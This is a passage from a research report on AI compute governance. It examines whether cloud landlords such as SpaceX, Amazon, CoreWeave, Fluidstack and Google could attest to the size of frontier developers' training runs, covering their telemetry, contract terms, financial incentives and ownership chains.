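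Cursor's computing is more clearly for model development, since its agreement includes improving models. Google has large data centers of its own and may simply be short of capacity, so its purpose is harder to determine.

### What the landlord may see

The text of the Anthropic agreements is not public, so only the companies' summaries are available. In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that it did not depend on them, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice.

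In its summary, SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". They cover Nvidia chips, ordinary processors, storage and networking. SpaceX therefore supplies the computing equipment as well as the building and electricity, and it probably keeps the hardware and network running. The customer still owns its content, its AI models and "related data". SpaceX also tells investors that the agreements let it take back capacity for its own projects if it needs to, presumably by giving notice.

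The summary does not mention who administers the operating systems, whether SpaceX's staff may inspect a machine while Anthropic is using it, or what either company must keep confidential. It also leaves unclear who owns the telemetry, because "related data" might include measurements of how busy the chips were, or only what Anthropic puts on the machines. A company that puts its most valuable models in a competitor's data center would presumably insist on encryption and tight limits on access. If so, SpaceX may see less of Anthropic's work than an ordinary cloud provider would.

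SpaceX must still know how many chips it has delivered and for how long, because it bills for them. At Colossus 1, electricity use would also be informative, because Anthropic has the whole building. At Colossus 2, SpaceX and several tenants share the site, so total electricity use shows little about any one of them, and SpaceX would need to measure each customer's machines separately.

### Open for the tenants, closed for the owner

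If the leading developers agreed to limit their training runs, SpaceX could attest to compliance on the machines that Anthropic and Google rent, but not on those that train Grok-5. At Colossus 2, it might be able to attest for some chips but not for others in the same building and on the same power supply.

In April, Cursor was an independent company renting machines from SpaceX, though the two were already working together on Grok. SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement with Cursor, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Once they merge, Cursor's machines will no longer count as rented to an outside company, and SpaceX's statements about Cursor's training will be no more credible than its statements about its own.

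Colossus 1 also gained an independent operator in May 2026, though its chips stayed where they were. It could lose that operator in spring 2027. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either company can give notice on the first agreement from January 2027, which would end it by early April, and on the second from March, which would end it by the end of May. If SpaceX then trained on the machines itself, they would again be outside what a cloud provider could attest.

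The rentals do make SpaceX a little easier to check. Anthropic and Google know how many chips they rent and would probably notice if they did not get them. An investigator could estimate the site's capacity independently, for example from satellite images, and subtract the tenants' chips. The remainder would be the most SpaceX could have used for its own models, though this limit would be loose if the estimate were poor. SpaceX could not hide a training run by attributing the chips to a tenant unless the tenant went along with it. When xAI had the site to itself, there were no tenants' chips to subtract.

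### A competitor as witness

A developer that rents computing to a rival has a stronger reason to report a broken promise than most companies that rent out computing. Oracle earns more when OpenAI uses more computing, whatever OpenAI does with it. SpaceXAI would lose ground if Anthropic secretly trained a much stronger model, so it has a reason to look for signs of such training. Its engineers also train frontier models and know what a large run looks like.

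SpaceX may also find it easier than other landlords to risk losing a tenant. It told the SEC that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing is scarce, or used for its own models. But that was in June, at the lower price. In the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. With that much revenue at stake, SpaceX might prefer not to examine its tenant too closely.

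The same rivalry gives SpaceX a motive to accuse Anthropic falsely. Heavy, steady use of many chips might be a forbidden training run or a batch of permitted work. If SpaceX reported a training run, Anthropic might have to disclose what it was really doing to clear itself, and a competitor would learn something either way. A false accusation could also help SpaceX escape its own obligations, if the agreement released the other parties once one of them broke it.

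SpaceX would also have leverage in any such dispute. It can end the agreements without giving a reason once the initial periods are over, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic could lose the capacity before its replacements are ready. Anthropic might then hesitate to contest an unfair report. But ending the agreements would also cost SpaceX billions of dollars in rent until it found new customers, so both companies might decide to keep quiet.

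Spying is probably the more immediate concern for a tenant. The telemetry that helps a witness identify a training run can also show a competitor when the run started and ended and how many chips it used, and the competitor might then guess the date of the next model. Network traffic could hint at how the developer divides a model among its chips. Anthropic therefore has more reason to withhold such measurements from SpaceX than from a landlord that develops no frontier models.

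The number of chip-hours is less of a problem. Both companies have a copy of the bill, and their interests are opposed. If Anthropic had promised restraint, SpaceX might gain from overstating Anthropic's use, and Anthropic from understating it. A figure that both signed would deserve some trust, unless they had agreed to protect each other.

Judging what the chips were doing is better left to someone other than SpaceX, such as an outside auditor, who could receive the telemetry directly if both companies allowed it. SpaceX could instead try to keep its data center staff apart from the people who develop Grok. That separation would have to constrain Musk, who is in charge of both groups as head of the company and was due to hold about 82% of the shareholder votes after its stock market listing.

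## Project Rainier: one customer's campus inside Amazon's cloud

Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with computing on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs. Its main campus is near New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the buildings, the network and the chips, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs them. Anthropic is presumably the "sole or predominant user", according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which makes the campus a dedicated cluster.

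Although the New Carlisle campus has only one customer, it is still mostly within cloud oversight. AWS rents out the machines there through its ordinary cloud service, so it should know how much computing Anthropic has as well as it knows this for any customer. But AWS has spent years making sure that its staff cannot see what customers do with their machines, and Amazon has a large financial stake in Anthropic.

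### Eighteen buildings in Indiana

The campus covers 1,200 acres of former farmland, and each building has more than 200,000 square feet of floor space, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates its growth:

| Date | Buildings running | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | Main evidence |
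|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 MW | Roofs complete for over five months |
| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 MW | Roofs and backup generators |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 MW | The pace of the earlier buildings |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | The usual delay after a roof is complete |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW | An air quality permit, the pace of the earlier buildings |

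The first figure has the best support. In October 2025 AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI counts one Trainium2 as about two thirds of an H100, so 500,000 would come to about 328,000 H100e.

The later figures involve more guesswork. The buildings use outside air for cooling, so Epoch AI can't count chillers as it did at Abilene. It also seems to have assumed newer chips in the last two buildings. Its figures work out to about 750 H100e per megawatt for the first 16 buildings and about 1,040 for the last two. The higher ratio is roughly what it uses for future buildings, where it expects Trainium3. If the last two buildings hold Trainium2 like the others, the campus has about 780,000 H100e.

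In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle second in the world by IT power but third by computing capacity, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. It has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less capacity, because Trainium2 does less computation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. To estimate computing capacity from electricity readings, an inspector would also need to know which chips were in the building.

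### The Mississippi sites

Epoch AI lists the user of two more Amazon sites, both in Mississippi, as "Anthropic (speculative)". Its *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026) puts the one in Canton at 214,000 H100e, and its *Amazon Ridgeland* (2026) puts the other at 171,000. The three sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, nearly a third of it at the two sites whose link to Anthropic is speculative.

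Some evidence supports this. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Rainier extends across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. The number of chips also fits. Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, when New Carlisle held about 700,000 by Epoch AI's estimate. That leaves at least 300,000 elsewhere, and Canton had room for about 325,000. But chips in Pennsylvania or in AWS's ordinary data centers could also make up the difference.

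None of this shows that Anthropic has the Mississippi sites to itself. Epoch AI thinks this is likely at Canton but less obvious than in Indiana. Satellite images are little help, and TechSpot quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it. AWS knows which customer is renting each machine, so it could settle the question for outsiders with a short statement about Canton and Ridgeland.

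### Inference by day, training by night

Amazon writes that Anthropic uses Rainier "to build and deploy" Claude, for both training and inference. It also says the project gives Anthropic more than five times the computing power it used to train its previous models. Amazon's account does not name a particular version of Claude, whereas OpenAI and Oracle have both named models that OpenAI trained at Abilene.

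In October 2025, most of the chips ran inference, according to Albergotti. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. This may have changed, as the campus has since more than doubled in size.

Switching like this makes billing records a poor guide to training. At peak speed, the whole campus could perform about 4.2 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 30 days. Suppose Anthropic trained on a quarter of the chips for ten hours a night. Training would then account for at most about a tenth of that total, but AWS's records of rented chips would look the same as if Anthropic had trained on every chip around the clock. AWS could truthfully certify the 30-day maximum, but a competitor would learn little from it about how much training Anthropic had done.

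When a training run stops each morning, Anthropic can save the model's state and resume that evening, so thirty nights of work may be a single run. If AWS judged each night separately, it might see nothing above the agreed size. AWS would have to add up the nights, and it would need some way to tell that they belonged to the same run.

### A landlord that designs the chips

Amazon describes Rainier as a cluster within Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS service that rents machines to any customer. Its basic unit is the UltraServer, which joins four servers of 16 Trainium2 chips each. Direct links called NeuronLinks connect the 64 chips, and a separate network, Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects the UltraServers within and between buildings.

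Amazon therefore controls more of the equipment than Oracle does at Abilene, where Nvidia makes the chips. Amazon writes that it has "visibility across the entire stack", from chip design to software. The phrase refers to its engineers' ability to understand and fix the equipment, and doesn't imply that they can watch a customer's work. But they should have a better idea than most operators of how much power a Trainium chip draws while training a model and how much traffic a large run sends between UltraServers.

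Because Amazon both designs and owns the Trainium chips, no outside seller can confirm its count, as Nvidia could for the chips it sold to Oracle or SpaceX. An investigator who doubted Amazon's count would have to ask the factories that make the chips. Amazon also has not published official power specifications for Trainium2 servers, which is one reason Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain.

Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Anthropic gives input on the design of the infrastructure as part of the partnership. Amazon's engineers may therefore learn about Anthropic's plans in meetings, regardless of what they can observe on the machines. An engineer who has discussed how to make a training run faster probably knows roughly how large it will be. But Amazon could not easily use this knowledge in an attestation, because the conversations are presumably confidential and cannot rule out work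 that Anthropic never mentioned.

### What Nitro hides from Amazon's staff

Every type of EC2 machine launched since the start of 2018 uses the Nitro System, a set of hardware and software that separates the customer's work from Amazon's controls. The system has three main parts (AWS, 2024). The Nitro Cards are small computers inside each server that handle its network and storage. The Nitro Security Chip protects the server's built-in software from unauthorized changes. The Nitro Hypervisor, a deliberately minimal program, divides a server into virtual machines. Servers rented as bare metal don't run the hypervisor, but they still have the Nitro Cards.

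In an ordinary data center, an administrator with enough privileges can log in to a server and inspect what is on it. AWS states that Nitro gives no one a way to do this or to read the memory of a customer's machine. Maintenance staff must use a fixed set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of them gives access to customer data. AWS says these protections also cover machines with Trainium chips. Amazon lists model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, among the things the operator must not be able to access.

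This occasionally prevents Amazon's engineers from investigating a fault on the machine where it occurred. They then have to work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS's claims are more believable because it accepts this inconvenience.

In late 2022, AWS hired an outside security firm, NCC Group, to examine the design (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, says in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the review affirmed all of AWS's security claims. NCC Group looked at the commands available to staff but left out the hypervisor, the firmware and the general services that control EC2, and it did the review before Amazon built Rainier. AWS has since added a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that one virtual machine cannot read another's data. That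 is good protection against other customers, but it does not directly concern what Amazon itself can measure.

### What AWS can still measure

The Nitro restrictions protect the content of a customer's work, but AWS still collects a good deal of information from outside the customer's software to bill the customer and keep the machines running.

| Information | Can AWS get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
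| Machines rented, and for how long | Yes | AWS bills for them |
| Electricity used by each building | Almost certainly | AWS runs the buildings |
| Broken or failing hardware | Yes | AWS repairs it |
| Amount of traffic between UltraServers | Probably | It crosses AWS's own network |
| How busy each Trainium chip is | Unclear | AWS monitors performance, but which measurements it takes is not public |
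| Code, training data, model weights | No | Nitro blocks access |

The amount of traffic between UltraServers could be especially useful for detecting training. During inference, a model may fit on one UltraServer or a few, so most traffic would stay on the NeuronLinks. If traffic between UltraServers rose sharply every evening, AWS could reasonably suspect training, even without reading its contents.

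Nitro could also allow better measurements. AWS says it can update the system in the background and monitor performance without touching customer data. Since Amazon designs the chips, the cards and the hypervisor, it could presumably add a counter that recorded only how many operations each chip performed. Oracle would need Nvidia's help to do the same. Anthropic would have to agree to the counter, and would want assurance that it revealed no more than promised.

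AWS also offers tools that let customers prove cryptographically what software a machine is running, which chip engineers call attestation. If these tools work on Trainium machines, Anthropic could use them to prove that certain machines were running approved inference software. AWS could confirm that Anthropic had not left any machines off the list.

### What the standard terms allow

AWS's contracts similarly distinguish content from usage. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* define content as the software and data a customer brings and any results the customer computes from them, so a trained model would count as content. Information about how a customer manages its machines, such as labels and permissions, is not content.

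In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) promises not to disclose content to governments or anyone else unless the law requires it. That promise does not cover usage data, though AWS's privacy notice applies to billing information. In an older version of the agreement, AWS (2021) reserved the right to process usage data to investigate fraud, abuse or violations of the agreement.

The service terms go a little further. They let AWS ask a customer for information about its content to verify that it is keeping to the agreement, and they require the customer to provide what AWS reasonably requests (AWS, 2026). If Anthropic's promise about training runs were part of its contract with AWS, a clause like this would let AWS ask Anthropic to explain a suspicious burst of activity. AWS could also suspend a customer in material breach.

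Anthropic almost certainly has a negotiated contract with different terms, but that contract is not public. Still, the standard terms show that confidentiality need not prevent an attestation about quantities. The main contractual obstacle is to disclosing what a model contains, which most versions of the scheme do not require.

### Supplier, investor and competitor

Amazon makes money from Anthropic in several ways. It rents Anthropic the machines at New Carlisle, which cost an estimated $39.3 billion. It has invested at least $8 billion in the company, so it gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable. It also sells access to Claude through its own cloud and keeps part of the revenue. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of such sales, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue.

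This gives Amazon reason to want Anthropic to train better models, including ones that a promise would forbid. Heim and colleagues named the two companies when they warned of collusion, and Amazon's stake has grown much larger since. Amazon would also find it harder than Oracle to replace its tenant. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, and a new customer would have to adapt its software to the chip. If Amazon lost Anthropic, it might be left with more than a million chips that few others were ready to use.

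Amazon also builds its own AI models, called Nova. In theory this gives it a motive to expose a cheating rival, as SpaceX has at Colossus. The motive is probably weak, because Amazon earns so much from Claude that it gains more than it loses when Anthropic succeeds. For the same reason, Amazon has less cause than SpaceX to make a false accusation or spy. Its service terms also forbid it from using a customer's content or individual usage data to compete with that customer.

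The risk to its other business might keep Amazon honest. Thousands of companies trust AWS with their data, and they would question its other assurances if investigators caught it signing a false statement for Anthropic. A lie about chip-hours would also be hard to maintain, because the bills, Anthropic's payments and the electricity use would all have to match. AWS already hires outside auditors to test its security and privacy controls and gives customers their report. The same kind of auditor could compare the billing, payment and electricity records. It would be much harder to catch Amazon if it chose not to look closely at what the traffic and power readings suggested.

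### Only part of Anthropic's computing

Amazon could vouch for only some of Anthropic's work, even if it were honest and attentive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025 (likely range 840,000 to 1.72 million). Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of the power and slightly less than half of the computing capacity. The rest was mostly Google's TPUs and Nvidia chips, some of which Anthropic also rented from Amazon.

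Anthropic has since taken on many more suppliers, including SpaceX and Google, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic also rents from neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack. Amazon has expanded as well, so its share of Anthropic's compute may not have fallen much. But if Anthropic promised not to train above a certain size and then broke that promise on Google's TPUs, the activity at New Carlisle might not change.

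## Leases from CoreWeave, Fluidstack and other neoclouds

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all rent machines from neoclouds, the largest of which is CoreWeave. According to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, CoreWeave has more than 850 MW of active power in 43 data centers, and nine of the ten leading model providers use it.

A neocloud is in some ways well placed to attest to its tenants' training. It usually owns and runs the machines, and unlike SpaceX, it is not competing with its tenants to build frontier models. But CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against a few customers' contracts, which could make it reluctant to report on those customers.

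### A contract before the building

CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue from committed contracts in the first quarter of 2026 and the rest from customers renting on demand, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to US regulators. At the end of March, it had $98.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, some of it as late as 2033.

Customers sign early partly because capacity is scarce and partly because CoreWeave often can't pay for the machines until they have signed. It typically leases a building for five to fifteen years and puts the customer's contract and the machines into a subsidiary, which borrows against both. In March 2026 one such subsidiary arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion, which it can draw in stages to buy and install equipment and must repay by March 2032. The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, but with limited exceptions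 they cannot pursue CoreWeave itself. On loans of this type, the customer's payments go toward the debt and CoreWeave gets what is left.

The lenders are therefore relying mainly on the customer, which lowers CoreWeave's borrowing costs. The effective interest rate was 7% on the March loan, compared with 10% on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds. By November some of those bonds were trading at yields above 16%, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. CoreWeave's finance chief said then that the company would tie new debt to sets of contracts.

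Customers also help finance CoreWeave by paying in advance. They advanced it $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave expects $9 billion in prepayments. Intrator told analysts that prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia would supply most of the capital it needs in 2027.

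These early contracts could give a verification scheme advance notice, since CoreWeave often knows who will get a large cluster before the building is ready. But the contract date does not reliably show when the machines will start work. In November 2025, CoreWeave announced that a developer was late with several data centers. The affected customer accepted a new schedule at the full contract value, according to Fortune (2025). An attestation would have to use the dates when CoreWeave handed over the machines.

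### A few large customers

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). By autumn 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend up to $22.4 billion with the company and Meta up to $14.2 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). Anthropic became a customer in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

These amounts are probably out of date, because CoreWeave's total backlog has since grown from $55.6 billion to $132.5 billion. CoreWeave does not name its main customers in its quarterly report, but "Customer A" supplied 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and "Customer B" supplied 20%. Customer A is probably Microsoft, since it supplied 72% a year earlier.

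CoreWeave has become less dependent on any one customer. Alpha Spread's summary of CoreWeave's November 2025 earnings call reports that no customer made up more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of the year. CoreWeave also gave one customer shares worth $350 million in March 2025 as part of a contract for AI computing. The filing doesn't name the customer, but it is likely OpenAI, which signed its first contract with CoreWeave that month.

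### Is the operator blind?

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) and several allied groups objected that providers "do not readily have access" to information such as a customer's AI training practices. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule ignored "market realities" about access to customer information.

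CoreWeave's descriptions of its service suggest that this is only partly true of a neocloud. CoreWeave rents out bare metal, but it also supplies software for assigning work to machines and a system called Mission Control that monitors single machines, whole racks and the fleet. Its technical documentation describes dashboards showing each chip's temperature, power draw and utilization, and automatic checks that take faulty machines out of service. Heim and colleagues found that only some providers collect this node data.

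CoreWeave has commercial reasons to collect records of how its machines are running. A single failed machine can interrupt a training run that uses thousands, so customers pay for quick detection and repair. Some contracts also entitle the customer to credits when machines are unavailable, and CoreWeave can't settle those claims without a record of which machines were working and when.

CoreWeave may hold even more detailed records for some customers. In May 2025 it paid $1.0 billion for Weights & Biases, whose software lets AI developers track their experiments. A developer that uses the hosted version sends a log of its training runs to a CoreWeave subsidiary. But the largest developers may well use their own tools, and CoreWeave would presumably need a customer's permission to show such a log to anyone.

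A customer that leases a whole cluster might also negotiate to run its own scheduler, switch off some of the monitoring software, or require CoreWeave to delete readings after a few days. The contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the standard monitoring applies to them.

The trade associations are probably right that a provider can't easily learn a customer's training practices. But a statement about the size of training runs requires only simpler facts, many of which CoreWeave's usual equipment could supply. CoreWeave also has a general idea of what its customers are doing. It testified to the US Senate that AI labs need its machines to train their next models.

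The quality of CoreWeave's records may be a bigger concern. As of March 2026, it reported material weaknesses in its financial controls, including poor controls over the computer systems behind its accounts and too little separation of duties among staff. CoreWeave says these weaknesses caused no material misstatement and it is fixing them. An auditor would still want those controls working before relying on CoreWeave's count of chip-hours.

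### The cost of reporting a customer

CoreWeave had $2.2 billion in cash at the end of March 2026 and $6.1 billion of debt to repay by the end of the year. Customer A was paying it more than $900 million a quarter, which CoreWeave could hardly afford to lose, even for a few months.

CoreWeave's use of customer contracts as loan collateral matters most for enforcement. If CoreWeave cut off a customer for breaking a promise, the customer might stop paying, and CoreWeave's subsidiary could then default on its loan. The lenders would therefore have good reason to oppose a cutoff. They might also want a say before CoreWeave added an attestation clause to one of these contracts.

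Reporting without a cutoff is less risky for the provider. A customer with a committed contract can't leave over a report unless the report breaches the contract. But it could retaliate later by placing its next order elsewhere or refusing to prepay. That threat has grown as CoreWeave has come to rely on prepayments, and it would be strongest shortly before a large renewal.

CoreWeave's mix of customers gives it some incentive not to cover up violations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compete with one another, and under an agreement among them each would depend on what CoreWeave said about the others. If CoreWeave covered up a violation by OpenAI and Anthropic found out, CoreWeave could lose Anthropic's business as well as its own reputation. A neocloud with a single large tenant has no rival tenant's business to lose.

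### Lake Mariner, link by link

Fluidstack is a smaller neocloud, and it needed a richer company to guarantee its leases at the Lake Mariner campus in New York State. TeraWulf, which began as a bitcoin miner, runs the campus and announced the ten-year leases in August 2025. Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack would owe if it stopped paying, which made it easier for TeraWulf to borrow money for construction. In return, Google received rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf.

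Epoch AI lists Fluidstack as the owner at Lake Mariner, and Anthropic and G42, the Abu Dhabi company behind Stargate UAE, as the users. It estimated that the site had about 110,000 H100 equivalents at the end of May 2026 and forecast 270,000 by the end of October, a third of what Amazon has at New Carlisle.

| Role | Company | What it could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | TeraWulf | Who leases each building, and how much electricity it uses |
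| Financial backer | Google | Whether Fluidstack is paying its rent |
| Operator | Fluidstack | When the machines were running, and probably how busy they were |
| Chip owner | Fluidstack, perhaps Anthropic for some | The number and type of chips |
| Tenants | Anthropic and G42 | Their own work |

The chip owner is the least certain entry. Epoch AI says in its notes on chip ownership that it assigns owners without strict legal criteria. It also reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. If some of them went to Lake Mariner, Anthropic would own chips that Fluidstack runs. Fluidstack could still report on their use, but it might bill only for space and maintenance, in which case its invoices would not show how many chip-hours Anthropic had used.

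G42 probably gets its capacity through a separate chain of leases. Its cloud company, Core42, agreed in December 2024 to lease space directly from TeraWulf, months before the Fluidstack deal. Fluidstack may therefore know nothing about G42's work, although both tenants appear in the same entry. A scheme that recruited only the listed owner could miss part of the campus.

Google competes with Anthropic, owns shares in it, and would have to pay if Fluidstack defaulted. It therefore has a financial reason to want Anthropic to keep paying Fluidstack, even though a broken promise by Anthropic would hurt Google's own AI business. Google's guarantee probably gives it access to financial information but not to telemetry, so it could confirm or disprove little about a training run.

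### When the customer is another cloud

Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. This could separate the operator from the final user at the Helios campus in West Texas, which Galaxy, a digital-asset company, owns and leases to CoreWeave. Epoch AI names Microsoft as the user and expected the campus to have about 160,000 H100 equivalents by mid-2026 and 480,000 by January 2028. Microsoft might use the chips itself or rent them to a developer such as OpenAI, one of its largest cloud customers. There seems to be no public record of which it does.

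If OpenAI were the final user, knowledge of its work would be spread along the chain as follows:

| Company | Knows the final user? | Knows the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Probably not | Only how much electricity the buildings use |
| CoreWeave | Only if Microsoft or OpenAI tells it | In part, from telemetry |
| Microsoft | Yes, from its own contract and bills | In part, if it manages the machines or receives CoreWeave's telemetry |
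| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

CoreWeave might see a large training run but be able to attribute it only to Microsoft. Microsoft would know that the machines were OpenAI's but might have poorer measurements. The two companies would have to match their records machine by machine and hour by hour to produce a useful attestation.

When one cloud rents chips from another, adding up their reports could give badly wrong totals. Suppose CoreWeave rents Microsoft 100,000 chips for 30 days, which comes to 72 million chip-hours. Microsoft passes on 50 million of them to OpenAI and keeps 22 million. If both clouds report what they rented out and an auditor adds the figures, the total is 122 million. If each cloud assumes the other will report, the total is zero. The auditor should attribute 50 million to OpenAI and 22 million to Microsoft, then check that the sum matches the 72 million chip-hours CoreWeave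 billed.

The user can also change during a lease. CoreWeave's accounts make an allowance for committed capacity that the company has the right to resell, so under some contracts a third company may use chips that a customer had reserved. A statement based only on the original lease would attribute that third company's work to the wrong customer.

Similar chains exist abroad. At Sines in Portugal, Start Campus provides the data center, the neocloud Nscale owns the computing hardware and Microsoft uses it, according to Epoch AI. The site had about 32,000 H100e in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects 470,000 by autumn 2027. An agreement that relied on American law to make operators report might not cover Nscale, a British company.

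### How many more companies must take part

Without neoclouds, the scheme would need five companies that rent computing to frontier developers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX. Adding CoreWeave, Fluidstack and TensorWave, which supplies OpenAI, would bring the number to eight. Nscale would be the ninth because of its lease to Microsoft. Epoch AI also names Nebius and Lambda among the major neoclouds and counts "at least dozens more". Lambda appears among the topics of The Information's report on Anthropic's computing deals, so it may already supply Anthropic.

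A size limit would keep the number of neoclouds manageable. In Epoch AI's list of large data centers, only two were due to have a site above 100,000 H100e by the middle of 2026: CoreWeave, at Helios and Denton in Texas, and Fluidstack, at Lake Mariner. Nscale would join them in 2027. But the list covers a minority of the world's AI computing. It also names no user for Denton, where Epoch AI expected about 250,000 H100e, so someone would have to ask CoreWeave who was using that site.

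Such a limit would also leave out many smaller sites. CoreWeave's data centers average about 20 MW, enough for roughly 25,000 H100e if they held the same chips as Abilene. A developer could rent several such sites from different neoclouds, which is the kind of splitting Egan and Heim warned about. The limit should apply to everything an operator rents to one developer, and smaller operators would still have to report a basic count of chips.

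No neocloud appears to have said publicly whether it would report on its customers' training runs. The trade associations objected in 2024 to a government mandate, and CCIA suggested in its letter that the rule on AI models be limited to countries of concern. CCIA also warned that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, bars providers from disclosing customer records without legal process. The law allows disclosure if the customer consents, so developers could remove this obstacle by consenting in the lease. A neocloud that needed the contract to secure its next loan would probably agree to report.

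## Google, Meta and Microsoft: developers with their own data centers

Google and Meta trained large models on their own machines before Colossus opened. In 2023, Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models on TPUs, the AI chips it designs, in several of its own data centers. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, on 16,000 of its Nvidia H100 chips.

At Google and Meta, the same company develops the models and operates the data centers, so in attesting to a training run it would be reporting on itself. Microsoft's position is mixed because it shares its largest AI sites with OpenAI.

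### Four uses for Google's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google's parent, Alphabet, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company. About three quarters of that capacity was in TPUs and the rest in Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, shares the chips with Google's other products and Google Cloud customers.

Alphabet's finance chief has said that Google Cloud used about half of the company's AI computing in 2025 and would use slightly more than half in 2026. This split doesn't cleanly separate outside customers from Google itself, because Google Cloud also runs Gemini for businesses, so its half includes some of DeepMind's computing. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and assumes that Cloud had exactly half.

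| Half | Use | Share of Google's AI computing | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Gemini for businesses | 18% | 10–30% |
| Cloud | Outside customers, including Anthropic | 32% | 20–40% |
| Internal | DeepMind's research and Gemini for consumers | 28% | 20–40% |
| Internal | Advertising, maps, translation and other products | 22% | 10–30% |

The ranges are wide because the evidence is indirect. One piece of evidence is an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of it pays for shared AI research, but it also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet does not say how much of the research money went to computing. Another is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepMind's training used roughly 40% of Google's computing. Epoch AI says its result involves "significant guesswork".

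Satellite images don't show which TPUs Google uses itself and which it rents out, because a TPU that trains Gemini needs the same building and cooling as one that Anthropic rents. Google can presumably also reassign many chips through software, so even an accurate estimate of the split might be out of date within days.

Subtracting the tenants' chips, as at Colossus, would give a competitor only an upper limit on DeepMind's use. The central estimates in the table put that limit at 68% of the fleet and DeepMind's use at 46%. The gap is large enough to hide a very big training run.

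### Google as a witness to its rivals

Google can attest to its cloud customers' work much as Amazon can. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, OpenAI signed a cloud deal with it in 2025, and Meta agreed that year to spend $10 billion with it over six years. Google could therefore report on at least some of the work of three of the other four leading developers. The fourth, SpaceXAI, rents 110,000 chips to Google, and this may be the only large cluster where an outside operator could report on Google's own work.

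Cloud attestation would cover developers unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so cloud providers could attest to most of it, but Google's and Meta's computing would remain largely uncovered. Google would also learn more about its rivals' training than they could learn about Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic might reasonably refuse cloud attestation unless Google and Meta accepted some other check on their own data centers.

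### Prometheus, Hyperion and the advertising business

Meta's largest operating site is Prometheus, in Ohio. Epoch AI puts it at 676 MW of IT power and 770,000 H100 equivalents, which makes it the fourth-largest AI data center in the world by either measure. Meta is building a larger campus, Hyperion, in Louisiana. It has committed more than $50 billion to the project, which covers 3,650 acres and will have 10 power plants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026).

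In July 2026, Meta announced another 1 GW data center in El Paso, Texas, as a joint venture with the investment company BlackRock. BlackRock would know what the venture had built and paid for. But Meta will presumably run the machines, and an investor has no obvious reason to monitor what runs on them.

Meta buys most of its AI chips, about 80% from Nvidia and 20% from AMD by computing capacity, so the sellers could check Meta's count of those chips. Google's TPUs, like Amazon's Trainium chips, have no outside seller who could do the same.

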